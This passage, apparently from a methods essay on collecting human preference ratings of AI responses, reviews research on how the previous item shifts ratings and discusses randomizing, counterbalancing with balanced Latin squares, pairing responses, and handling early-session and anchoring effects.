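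The fourth experiment is the most informative because its 24 participants didn't rate the first photograph, so neither anchoring on the last number nor a habit of pressing the same key can explain the result. Participants watched for a red dot on the first photograph, saw a brief masking image, and then rated a neutral photograph. They still rated it 0.15 standard deviations higher after a liked photograph. Chang and colleagues conclude that the feeling left by one picture affects how people rate the next. However, the result only just reached statistical significance, and some participants may have silently judged the first photograph anyway.

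These results are hard to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues, who found that attractive faces had no net effect on the next rating. Chang and colleagues always showed a clearly liked or disliked item first and a neutral one second, and they let participants in the rating experiments look for as long as they wished. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, and with samples this small, chance might also account for part of it.

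### Yelp and Amazon reviews

Online reviews suggest a contrast effect. Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019), in *Decision contamination in the wild*, analyzed 2.2 million Yelp reviews of businesses and more than 4 million Amazon reviews of films and television. On both sites, each extra star in a reviewer's previous rating was associated with a current rating about 0.16 stars lower, relative to the reviewer's average. This association was roughly half as strong for the rating two reviews back and almost vanished by the seventh. A one-star review raised the next rating by more than a five-star review lowered it, and a review of about four stars left it unchanged.

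The large samples give a very precise estimate of the slope, but they don't establish its cause. Vinson and colleagues point out that someone who has had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully and give it a higher rating because it is better.

A second problem is that Vinson and colleagues compared each rating with the average of the same reviewer's other ratings, which includes the previous rating. For someone with five reviews, an extra star on the previous review raises the average of the other four by a quarter of a star. The current rating then looks a quarter of a star lower by comparison, whatever the reviewer thought. The Yelp data contain only about four reviews per reviewer, so this arithmetic could account for much of the apparent contrast.

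The artifact could also explain why the effect fades. Only people who wrote many reviews have one seven places back, and a single rating hardly changes their average. When Vinson and colleagues shuffled the reviews, the effect disappeared, but a shuffle that can pair a review with itself would cancel the artifact too. The study is therefore weak evidence for contrast. It is weaker still for rating sessions, where participants see the next response within a minute or two and don't choose it.

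### What decides the direction

The best-known proposal is that the shift depends on perceived similarity. According to the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler, whose account Chang and colleagues summarize, people who focus on what an item shares with the standard they compare it with judge it closer to that standard, while people who focus on the differences judge it further away. After giving a careful legal explanation a high rating, a participant might rate a second careful one higher than they otherwise would, and a careless one lower.

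Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested image sets that varied in how similar their images were to each other. Each experiment had about 50 participants, except that only 35 remained in the ellipse experiment after a comprehension check. Each participant rated 75 images three times on a slider from 1 to 7. The researchers used each participant's first-round rating of an image as a measure of how that person saw it, then estimated how the previous image and its latest rating affected the next rating.

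| Images | Effect of the previous rating | Effect of the previous image |
|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Sunsets | +0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| One model in a photo shoot | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Ellipses | +0.22 | −0.09 |

The pull toward the previous rating grew as the images became more alike, which fits Mussweiler's account. But contrast also grew, which we wouldn't expect if similar items simply produced assimilation and dissimilar ones produced contrast. Similarity may determine whether the previous item affects the rating at all, rather than the direction of the effect.

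The pattern may also reflect how unsure people were of their ratings. For the varied photographs, an extra point in a participant's first rating predicted 0.86 extra points in a later one, compared with 0.59 for sunsets and 0.45 for the photo shoot. People were evidently less sure when the images were alike, so they may have relied on their previous rating. The ellipses are a further complication, because participants rated how squashed they were rather than how beautiful.

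Order made a noticeable difference to ratings of the most similar sets of images. When participants rated these sets a second time, the variance of the change in their ratings was about 12% higher for the photo shoot, and 25% higher for the ellipses, in a new order than in the original one. If AI responses behave like these images, carryover would be greater in a session of 40 apologetic emails than in a session of 40 answers to unrelated prompts, where it would be small.

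The kind of question may also matter. According to Vinson and colleagues' summary of the laboratory work, people who try to identify the exact size or loudness of a stimulus tend to err toward the previous one. When they sort the same stimuli into categories such as small, medium and large, their answers tend to move away from it. Vinson and colleagues regarded star ratings as a form of categorization, so they expected contrast. However, this pattern does not fit Chang and colleagues' finding of assimilation when people chose between "prefer" and "do not prefer", which is about as categorical as a task can be.

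Whether raters notice the previous response's influence may also affect how their next rating shifts. In the research that Chang and colleagues review, people who don't notice an influence tend to go along with it, while those who do tend to correct for it and may overcorrect. None of Chang and colleagues' own participants guessed the purpose of the experiments. Warning raters may not help. Pombo and colleagues cite work by Tousignant and Bodner in which contrast between photographs persisted even when participants had been told about it.

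None of these factors is well enough established to predict the direction of the effect on a new task, so a team that needs to know the direction for its own responses has to measure it. Similarity has the best support, but mostly as an influence on the size of the effect.

### Text annotation

The closest direct test on language data is the 2017 study by Mathur and colleagues, which reanalyzed labels from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Their regression was

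label = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × reference label + noise,

where the reference label comes from experts or from the average of many workers. If workers judge each item on its own, β1 is zero. A positive β1 indicates assimilation. A negative one indicates contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

β1 was negative in two datasets of yes-or-no labels. In one, workers judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, and in the other, they judged which of two events happened first. Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version of the regression and allowed for each worker's general tendency to answer "true". After they excluded workers who gave every item the same label, β1 was −0.19 for the sentences and −0.51 for the events. If an item has a 50% chance of being labeled "true" after a "false", its chance after a "true" is about 45% for the sentences and 37% for the events.

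The effect also appeared among competent workers, those who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, with values of −0.17 and −0.57. With every worker included, neither dataset showed a significant effect. Mathur and colleagues don't choose between contrast and the gambler's fallacy, but the fallacy seems the more natural explanation because it is hard to see how one true statement would make the next look less true.

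Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no reliable effect among the better workers. Each worker rated a headline for six emotions and for how positive it was, so six other ratings separated one anger rating from the next.

The ratings of machine translations are the most relevant to AI responses. Workers used a 100-point slider, which started at the middle each time, to rate how much of a reference translation's meaning the machine translation had kept. At least 15 people rated each of the 12 sets of 100 items. Deliberately damaged versions, professional translations and exact repeats were hidden among the translations, and Mathur and colleagues used them to grade the workers. They also rescaled each worker's ratings to a common mean and standard deviation.

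This time β1 was positive. The table gives it for the full set and for each third of it.

| Workers | Full set | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Rejected for poor quality | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 |

Careful workers' previous ratings barely affected their next ones. If the standard deviation of their ratings was 25 points, a previous rating 25 points higher raised the next one by less than a point. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because workers were still getting used to the scale at first. The rejected workers showed a much larger effect that didn't fade. Someone who isn't really reading has little to go on except their last rating, so careless participants may cause much of the carryover in an unfiltered dataset.

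The regression leaves out the previous translation's quality, so the small coefficient of 0.03 is what remains after any contrast has offset the assimilation, as in the example with the three participants. The previous translation could therefore have mattered more than the coefficient suggests.

### The gap that averaging didn't remove

Everyone who rated a given set saw it in the same order, so Mathur and colleagues could check whether averaging over workers removes the error. They divided the translations into thirds by the score of the preceding translation. With a single rating per translation, those that followed a high-scoring translation scored an average of 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.14 with 5 ratings per translation, 0.13 with 10 and still 0.12 with 15. They conclude that the shared order biases even the average.

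By my calculation, a coefficient of 0.03 accounts for only about 0.07 of that gap, because the averages of the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped distribution lie about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and 0.03 × 2.2 is about 0.07. Part of the gap may therefore reflect real differences between the translations that happened to follow good ones and those that followed bad ones. Each third holds only about 400 items. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.7, chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by about 0.05. Extra raters can't remove such a difference, because they all rate the same translations.

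The coefficient could also be too low. The reference score here is the average of workers who all saw the same order, so it already includes any shift they share. If half of the variation in one worker's ratings is common to all workers, the true coefficient would be about 0.06, which would account for a gap of 0.13. With only one order per set, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Giving each worker a separate random order, as Mathur and colleagues propose, would answer that question and also turn the shift into ordinary noise.

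The effect probably doesn't change the ranking of translation systems, because each system's output follows good and bad translations about equally often. But it probably does distort the scores of individual translations, and preference pairs depend on scores of individual responses.

### What we know about AI responses

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the quality or rating of one AI response shifts a person's rating of the next. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports large experiments on people labeling product reviews, but these concern the lasting influence of the first few reviews, not how each review affects the next one.

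*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* used a format close to the running example, with whole documents and a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of subjective texts, which is a contrast effect. The annotator said this in an interview after two annotators had rescored 250 texts, four months after first scoring them. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42. The changed order of the texts may be one reason, but the study didn't measure its effect. Most of the 250 texts were chosen because annotators had disagreed sharply about them, so their scores would probably have changed anyway.

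Broukhim and colleagues come closest to testing this with actual AI responses. They found that the second response in a pair had an advantage of about 2.6 points, similar for text and audio, but this doesn't show whether contrast or assimilation was at work. If two responses are both good, contrast should make the second look worse, and if both are bad, it should make the second look better. Assimilation should do the reverse. Either effect would largely cancel out when averaged over good and bad pairs, so the 2.6 points probably have some other cause. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether the second response's advantage depends on how good the first one was.

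Until someone does, the plausible range is wide. Suppose that in the 40-response session, a participant rated the response just before the worse answer to a prompt 40 points higher than the response just before the better answer. With the coefficient of 0.03 from careful translation raters, the worse answer would gain 1.2 points on the better one. With a pull of 0.2, as in the face ratings, and no contrast to offset it, the gain would be 8 points. The smaller gain would lower the better answer's chance of winning in the earlier example from 68% to 66%, and the larger would lower it to 54%, as the 8-point context difference did there.

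## Randomizing and counterbalancing the order

When everyone rates the responses in the same order, averaging over more people doesn't remove the order effects they share. Giving each participant a new random order makes those effects vary from person to person, and this takes almost no extra effort when software runs the session.

Shuffling the responses only once does not help, because all the participants still see them in the same order. Software can cause the same problem by accident if it restarts its random-number generator from the same starting value for each participant, so it's worth comparing the first few participants' orders before collecting more data.

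### One shared order or many

If a response's place in a fixed order raises its rating by 4 points, its average will be 4 points too high whether 12 people rate it or 1,200. If each rater has a separate order, the effect varies because the response follows a strong answer for some raters and a weak one for others. If these effects are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, the resulting error in the average of 12 ratings has a standard deviation of 4/√12, or about 1.2 points.

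The error from order depends on the number of different orders. Three orders shared among 12 raters produce less error than one, but adding raters to those three orders doesn't reduce it further.

| Raters | Order error with one order | With three orders | With an order each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 48 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The 15 points of ordinary noise assumed earlier produce an error of about 4.3 points in an average of 12 ratings, so a single shared order adds about as much error to the average as the noise does.

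Giving each person a separate random order also helps when people leave early, because the missing ratings fall on different responses. In a fixed order, they always fall on the responses at the end. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, four of the text participants stopped early, and the researchers kept the ratings they had completed.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, changed from a fixed order to a random one partway through their study. Experienced workers each rated five AI responses to a task from their own occupation, on a scale from 1 to 9. The first 12,640 ratings came from a fixed order and the next 48,205 from randomized orders. Responses rated 7 or more counted as acceptable, and the main question was how quickly the share of acceptable responses falls as tasks get longer. When the share starts at 60%, a tenfold increase in task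 length lowers it by about 9 percentage points in the fixed-order data and about 6 in the randomized data.

That difference is too large to be due to chance, but order may not be the only cause, because the two sets of ratings also come from different months. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the fixed order doesn't meaningfully change their results. This is true of their combined estimate, mainly because four-fifths of its ratings came from random orders. They would have reported a decline about a third steeper if they had used only the early ratings.

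### Balanced Latin squares

Counterbalancing assigns orders by a plan instead of at random. One such plan is a Latin square, a set of orders in which every response occupies every position exactly once. A Latin square can still place the same response before another too often. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* gives the example of A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A, where B follows A in every order except the one it starts. If A is outstanding, B will seem worse by comparison in both of those orders.

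A balanced Latin square fixes the neighbors too. For four responses, it needs four orders:

| Participant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each response appears in every position once and immediately follows every other response once. For example, response 3 follows response 4 in the first order, response 2 in the second and response 1 in the fourth, and it comes first in the third.

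Each row comes from adding 1 to every number in the row above, with 4 going back to 1. The first row is chosen so that the steps between neighbors are all different. They are 1, 2 and 3, counting upward and wrapping around after 4. Adding 1 keeps the steps the same but changes the responses they start from. Over four rows, each step starts once from each response, so every response comes immediately after every other response exactly once. For six responses, the first row can be 1-2-6-3-5-4.

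The construction fails for an odd number of responses. With five, the steps would have to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. They add up to 10, a multiple of five, so the row would end on the response it started with. For odd numbers, Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to achieve balance with twice as many orders as responses.

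The square's advantage over shuffling depends on the size of the position effect. Suppose being shown first adds 4 points to a response's rating, and 12 people each rate four responses. With three copies of the square, each response comes first exactly three times, so the bonus cancels from every comparison. With 12 independent shuffles, one response might come first five times and another only once. The resulting error in the difference between two average ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, compared with 6.1 from ordinary noise. Using the square therefore improves precision about as much as recruiting 2% more raters. If the first-position bonus were 15 points, it would help as much as recruiting 25% more. These percentages don't depend on the number of raters, because both errors shrink at the same rate as more people take part.

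A balanced square is clearly better than shuffling when there are few responses and the order effects are large compared with the noise. Food researchers have these conditions more often than AI developers do. The square is also useful for measuring the influence of the previous response, which is what Williams designed it for. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) adapted Williams's designs for consumer tests in which people rate a series of samples.

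Any such square still has a small imbalance because a response never follows itself, so the best response has slightly weaker predecessors on average than the worst one does. If raters contrast each response with the previous one, this slightly widens the gaps between ratings but doesn't change the responses' ranking. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that repeating the last item in every sequence removes the imbalance. With AI responses, though, participants would notice that they had just rated the same text.

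### Why 40 responses are too many

A balanced square for 40 responses needs 40 orders, so 40 people must each rate all 40 responses. There are 1,560 ordered pairs of responses that could appear back to back. Twelve raters can cover at most 468 of these pairs, or 30%. Even with all 40 raters, each pair occurs only once, so any estimate of its effect would depend on a single noisy rating.

Balance is also lost if a few people drop out, because the square is then incomplete. *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) describes alternatives for odd numbers of samples that reach balance at twice as many group sizes, which helps when nobody knows how many consumers will turn up. Balancing the influence of responses further back is harder. Williams's designs for this need n(n − 1) orders, which is 12 for four responses, and n must be a prime or a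 power of a prime.

For the 40-response session, it is better to balance the order of blocks than of individual responses. The team can divide the responses into four blocks of ten, order the blocks using the four-item square above, and shuffle the responses within each block separately for each rater. With 12 raters, every response then appears in each quarter of the session three times. However, responses from the same block always stay close together, so each block needs a good mix of quality.

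A team can also balance the order of the kinds of response and randomly choose which response of each kind goes in each position. Brooks (2012), in *Counterbalancing for Serial Order Carryover Effects in Experimental Condition Orders*, draws each kind as a point on a diagram, with an arrow for every possible succession. A route that uses each arrow once gives a balanced order. For two models, A and B, the route A-A-B-B-A contains all four successions. In a session of 40 responses, a longer route can include three of the successions ten times each and the fourth nine times. A plain shuffle comes close to this balance, since A follows A 9.5 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6.

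### Back to back or far apart

The running example scatters the two responses to each prompt across the session. In a plain shuffle of 40 responses, the two are about 14 places apart on average, so someone who becomes 10 points stricter over the session would rate the later one about 3.5 points too low relative to the earlier one. Placing the two next to each other reduces this difference to about a quarter of a point. It also gives them nearly the same recent context, which rules out the reversal described earlier, where one response followed a strong run and the other a weak run. Participants also need to read each prompt only once.

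There is good evidence for giving both responses to the same person. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated thousands of smaller studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. They measured how often a repeated study would reproduce the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly. For English–German translation, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this figure compared with having no such rule. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less. Some of the gain therefore comes from having the same person judge answers to the same input, not only from spreading strict and lenient raters evenly over the systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*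 (2025) adopted the rule. However, neither study compared placing the responses next to each other with placing them apart.

When two responses are adjacent, the first always affects the rating of the second. Suppose two answers both have a quality of 70 in a session that averages 50. If contrast lowers a rating by a fifth of the previous response's lead over that average, the second answer loses 4 points. When everyone sees the same answer first, it wins about 57% of the time, and a reward model learns a preference that doesn't exist. Reversing the order for half the participants brings the share back to 50%. It also balances out any general advantage of the second position, such as the one Broukhim and colleagues found with counterbalanced pairs.

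Each participant should also see both orders, with model A's answer first for ten prompts and second for the other ten. If half the participants always see model A first and the other half always see it second, a difference between the two groups of people could be mistaken for an effect of order.

Placing the two responses in a pair far apart replaces this systematic bias with random scatter. If the qualities of the preceding responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the same contrast adds a scatter of 4 points to each rating, which hardly matters next to the ordinary noise. A plain shuffle leaves about one of the 20 pairs adjacent, so the team has to constrain the shuffle to guarantee separation. Redrawing the order until no pairs are adjacent takes about three attempts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, used a similar constraint. Each of its 12 participants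 had a shuffled set of comparisons in which the same advertised product or company never appeared twice in a row.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) find no evidence that choosing directly between two AI responses produces better labels than rating each one separately. They had 33 students judge 720 pairs of responses both by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two, at different times and in reshuffled orders. When "no preference" counted as its own answer, two people judging the same pair agreed 54% of the time if their preferences were taken from separate ratings and 59% if they chose directly. When "no preference" from either person counted as compatible with any answer, agreement was 86% for separate ratings and 81% for direct choices.

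The same person's answers in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. That may be right, but people also sometimes change their minds when they answer the same question twice, and the study didn't measure how often.

They also used the ratings to check the choices for position bias. People chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. This difference is more likely due to quality than position, because the first responses had also received more top scores when people rated them singly, 23% against 16%.

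For preference pairs, the sensible default is therefore to place the two responses next to each other and reverse their order for half the participants. The large gain in the translation study came from having the same rater judge the responses, and placing them together also protects against drift. Separate placement makes more sense if the team needs to know how good each response seems by itself, for instance because its users will see only one.

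### Letting an algorithm choose the next item

A more ambitious approach chooses each item based on the participant's recent decisions. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) started from 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate program. A classifier trained on the applications had lower confidence in a reviewer's decision the longer it had been since that reviewer's last acceptance. Echterhoff and colleagues took this as a sign that reviewers anchor on their recent decisions and, after a run of weak applicants, admit candidates they should reject.

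Experimenting on real applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers tested their remedy on product reviews. Ninety crowdworkers read a sequence of 10 to 50 reviews and said whether each product interested them. Some sequences were in random order. Others alternated strong and weak reviews, depending on the participant's previous answer. In the most elaborate version, a neural network simulated the participant's decisions and estimated how anchored the person was, and a second algorithm learned to choose the next review to reduce that estimate.

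The researchers compared each answer with the star rating that the review's author had given the product. Alternation raised agreement by 3 percentage points over random order, and the learned orders raised it by 7. They measured bias as the correlation between a decision and the number of decisions since the last "yes". This correlation moved from −0.22 in random order to −0.20 with alternation, and to −0.19 and −0.15 with the two learned methods.

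The bias measure is doubtful because someone who rarely says yes has both long gaps between yeses and few yeses, so pooling choosy and easygoing people produces a negative correlation even if order has no effect. Taken at face value, the correlation also has the wrong sign, since it means people were less likely to say yes after a long run of noes. The agreement figures are more persuasive, though someone who reads a glowing review of a cookbook may still not want a cookbook. If the experiment's 3,570 decisions were split evenly among the four ways of ordering, the standard error of a difference in agreement would be nearly 2 points, or more after allowing for each person having made many decisions. Chance could easily explain the gain from simple alternation, but probably not the gain from the learned orders.

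Even so, the method is risky for preference data. Suppose strong responses have a quality of 80 and weak ones 40, and the software alternates them. With the contrast used above, each response classed as strong gains 4 points from following a weak one, and each response classed as weak loses 4. Two equally good responses that the classifier puts in different classes would be rated 8 points apart. If the classifier is biased toward long answers, the human ratings will pick up that bias, and adding raters won't remove it. Random orders avoid this problem because the response that comes before another doesn't depend on how the classifier labeled either one.

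### The limits of random order

Shuffling helps only when ratings are averaged, and it doesn't correct any single rating. A participant who reads a decent answer right after a brilliant one may still mark it down, and the team can't tell from that rating alone whether this happened.

That matters because many datasets contain one rating per response. In the PRISM dataset described earlier, only the person who had the conversation rated its responses. Riley and colleagues recommend a single rater per item, because a fixed budget then covers more items, and their simulated studies were more stable that way. They wanted to rank translation systems, so order effects could average out over the documents, but those effects don't average out for a single document or preference pair.

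Randomizing the order helps a reward model trained on thousands of pairs much as it helps the system ranking. The individual labels are as unreliable as before, but their errors no longer favor one model or style.

Shuffling also doesn't change the overall mix of responses in a session, so a middling response in a mostly strong session will get a low rating in any order. If all raters become careless near the end, random orders spread the careless ratings over all the responses but don't make the raters more careful.

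### Records to keep

Studies need to record the full order in which each participant actually saw the responses. Position numbers are enough to reconstruct it only if the log also covers practice items, attention checks and anything the participant skipped. With the full order, an analyst can work out what preceded each response, how strong the previous dozen were, and how far apart the two responses to a prompt appeared, none of which is possible with the final ratings alone.

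The software should record the order in which participants actually see the responses, which can differ from the planned order because people reload pages and go back. It should save an entry each time it displays a response, with the session identifier, the response's identifier, its position and the time, and another entry when the participant submits a rating. Timestamps show who rushed and who took an hour's break after response 20, which may have reset their rating standard. Broukhim and colleagues also saved which response of each pair came first, how long each decision took, and any changes participants made to a rating before submitting it. Those changes are especially useful for adjacent pairs, since someone who lowers the first rating after reading the second response has compared the two directly.

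The team should also record how it generated the orders, including any constraints, and the date of any change. Mertens and colleagues could compare ratings from fixed and randomized orders only because they knew which kind of order each rating came from.

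## The first responses and the use of practice items

People rate the first few responses in a session differently from the rest. They don't yet know how good or bad the others will be, so they have little basis for deciding what a score of 80 means. Randomizing the order gives each response an equal chance of coming first, but it doesn't remove this effect.

### Keeping the ends of the scale in reserve

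*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) argues that people avoid extreme ratings early in a series so they can stay consistent with whatever comes later. A participant who rates the first excellent answer 98 out of 100 leaves almost no room for a better one, so a 75 is safer. As a result, early ratings are too low for good performances and too high for poor ones.

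In a set of experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of oral exams. Good exams received an A 11.5% of the time when graded fifth in a series of six, and never when graded first. Poor exams received an F 30.6% of the time when graded fifth and 22.4% of the time when graded first.

Merely expecting more items can have this effect. In an experiment by Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged a single gymnastics performance as good, average or bad. Among those who expected to judge only that one, 57% chose "good" or "bad", compared with 25% of those who expected a series. Both groups had seen the same thing, so contrast with earlier items can't explain the difference. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only about 20 people.

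Results from real contests are mixed. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that scores in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating rose with position. Judges who save the ends of the scale for later would produce this pattern if most contestants are good, because they would mainly be holding back high marks. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found instead that expert judges on a televised baking competition favored the first dish in blind tastings. But those judges rank the dishes, so they have no ends of a scale to save.

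Early ratings can also influence later ones through a wish to be consistent. A participant who gave 70 to a good answer at the start may, out of fairness, give 70 to an equally good answer an hour later, even if it now seems worth 90. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects* proposes the wish to be or appear consistent as a cause of position effects in legal decisions, including 386,109 rulings by US immigration judges on asylum requests. This consistency is fairly harmless for preference pairs, because a participant who keeps the same standard, even an odd one, still rates the better response higher, which may not happen if the standard changes midway.

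### The same circles in different positions

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied early ratings using circles, whose sizes can be measured objectively. Online workers saw the circles one at a time and put each into one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They knew how many circles to expect, couldn't go back, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

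In the first experiment, 240 participants each rated five circles, and two people saw each of the 120 possible orders. The circles' average ratings were closest together in the first position and spread out later. The two smallest circles got lower ratings the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Bigger circles still scored higher in the first position. Wang and Pananjady suspect that shapes in the instructions and the size of the screen had already given people a rough standard.

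In the second experiment, 50 participants each rated ten circles on a scale from 1 to 10. Half saw five small circles and then five large ones. The other half saw the five large circles twice. The average rating of the last five circles was 8.99 for people who had started with small ones and 6.78 for people who had started with large ones.

The instructions account for much of that gap. Participants had to say where each circle stood in the whole set. Five large circles should average 8 if the set also contains five small ones, because the large ones belong in the top five bins, but they should average 5.5 if they are the whole set. Perfect answers would therefore have differed by 2.5 points, slightly more than the actual 2.2. So the comparison shows that people can pick up a new standard from five items, but not whether they would do so if asked simply how good something is. Better evidence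 of an order effect comes from within the second group, where the large circles averaged 7.94 on their first showing and 6.78 on their second, although the correct answers hadn't changed.

The third experiment is the closest to a preference pair. Fifty participants saw five circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest. The last circle is larger than the first, but it follows three that are larger still. Only 10 of the 50 rated it above the first circle. Wang and Pananjady then asked which of the two had been larger. Of the 25 who remembered correctly, 16 had given the larger one a lower rating. Because these 16 knew which circle was larger, the most likely explanation for their ratings is that they changed how they used the scale.

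Another 50 participants saw the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, in which the last circle really is the smallest, and 49 of them got the comparison right. If these answers had been preference labels, 59% of the labels across both groups would have been correct, even though anyone could tell the circles apart side by side.

### Rating without knowing what comes next

Wang and Pananjady propose a simple rule for what people do. If an item appears in position t, and its rank among the items so far is r, counting up from the worst, then

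score = r / (t + 1).

The first item always scores 1/2, because the participant has nothing to compare it with. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. Even after five items, the best scores only 5/6 and the worst 1/6, so the rule leaves room at both ends of the scale. The rule is close to Parducci's frequency principle, except that the set of items grows during the session. It does not take the range of the items into account.

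For the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, the rule gives these scores:

| Position | Circle | Rank so far | Score | Score knowing all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last circle gets the correct score, but the first, which the participant had to rate before seeing the others, gets a score that is far too high. As a result, the smaller circle scores 1/2 and the larger one scores 1/3.

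Wang and Pananjady also prove that a well-meaning participant can't do better than this rule. They assume that the participant wants each score to match the item's final rank among all n items, divided by n + 1, that every order is equally likely, and that the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size.

The total penalty is a sum with one term for each item, so the participant can minimize each term separately. With squared penalties, the best report is the average of the values that are still possible. What remains is to find the average final rank of an item that currently ranks r out of t. The n − t items still to come will fall below, between or above the t items already seen, which makes t + 1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap receives (n − t)/(t + 1) of them on average. An item ranked r has r gaps below it, so its expected final rank is

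r + r(n − t)/(t + 1) = r(n + 1)/(t + 1).

Dividing by n + 1 gives r/(t + 1). This doesn't depend on n, so the participant doesn't need to know how long the session is.

With five circles, scoring the first one 1/2 gives an expected squared error of 2/36. Scoring it 1/6 would be exactly right if it were the smallest, but the expected squared error is three times as large.

A participant who rates the first response 50 and a better one 33 half an hour later may be working carefully. A team that screens out participants for such reversals will lose some of its good raters. Paying for more care won't help, because the participant lacked information about the other responses when rating the first.

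Despite the proof, someone who remembered scoring the first circle 1/2 could have avoided a reversal by giving the last one 0.6, which would have put all five circles in the right order. But the last circle's score would have been less accurate, and Wang and Pananjady were paying for accurate scores, so the 16 people who reversed an order they remembered may have been following the incentive. A team that wants preference pairs could instead tell participants that the order of the responses matters more than the exact numbers. It would be worth testing whether people can follow that instruction over 40 responses.

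Without noise, the rule always puts adjacent items in the right order, which is another reason to place the two responses to a prompt next to each other. If they are scattered, about 8 of the 20 pairs in the running example will include at least one of the first nine responses. When both responses in such a pair are good, the later one has an unfair advantage, and when both are bad, the earlier one does.

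### Displayed numbers

Raters can also shift their ratings toward a number on the screen, whatever the other responses are like. The main experiment on chatbots, *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020), is fairly old. In it, 77 crowdworkers rated 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations, with one reply from each of three models in every set. They rated readability and coherence using any numbers they liked. About half the workers also saw a standard reply labeled as 100 on both qualities. The experiment also varied whether the two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

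| Questions | Average rating without the standard | Average rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| On one screen | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| On separate screens | 61.3 | 69.0 |

Workers who saw the standard also agreed with each other more in three of the four comparisons. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement for ratings on separate screens rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability. Santhanam and colleagues warn that agreement of this kind may come from anchoring. It may also come from the standard giving workers a common unit, which people lack when they can use any numbers they like. Neither explanation would mean that the ratings became more accurate.

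Santhanam and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the number from that of the standard reply. General research on anchoring makes the number a plausible cause. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*) found that people adjust too little from a starting number partly because they are reluctant to make adjustments that seem extreme.

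For preference pairs, a number that stays the same on the screen matters less than one that changes, because raising both ratings equally doesn't affect which is higher. If the screen shows a different number beside each response, such as an AI model's suggested score, those numbers can determine which response gets the higher rating.

Newer tests mostly use AI models as the raters. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that including an earlier score in the prompt, along with details such as the number of attempts, moved the models' ratings by up to 0.71 standard deviations. On a set of items with human-checked labels, an incorrect earlier label turned 10% of correct judgments into wrong ones. We can't assume people would shift by the same amount, but hiding earlier scores has no downside.

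### Checklists before the rating

Instructions can change what people look for. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to check AI responses for ten kinds of error, such as irrelevance or factual mistakes, and then rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 5. A second group gave only the overall rating, using whatever criteria they thought important. For almost every kind of error, the checklist group's overall ratings tracked the errors more closely than the second group's did, which Hosking and colleagues call a priming effect.

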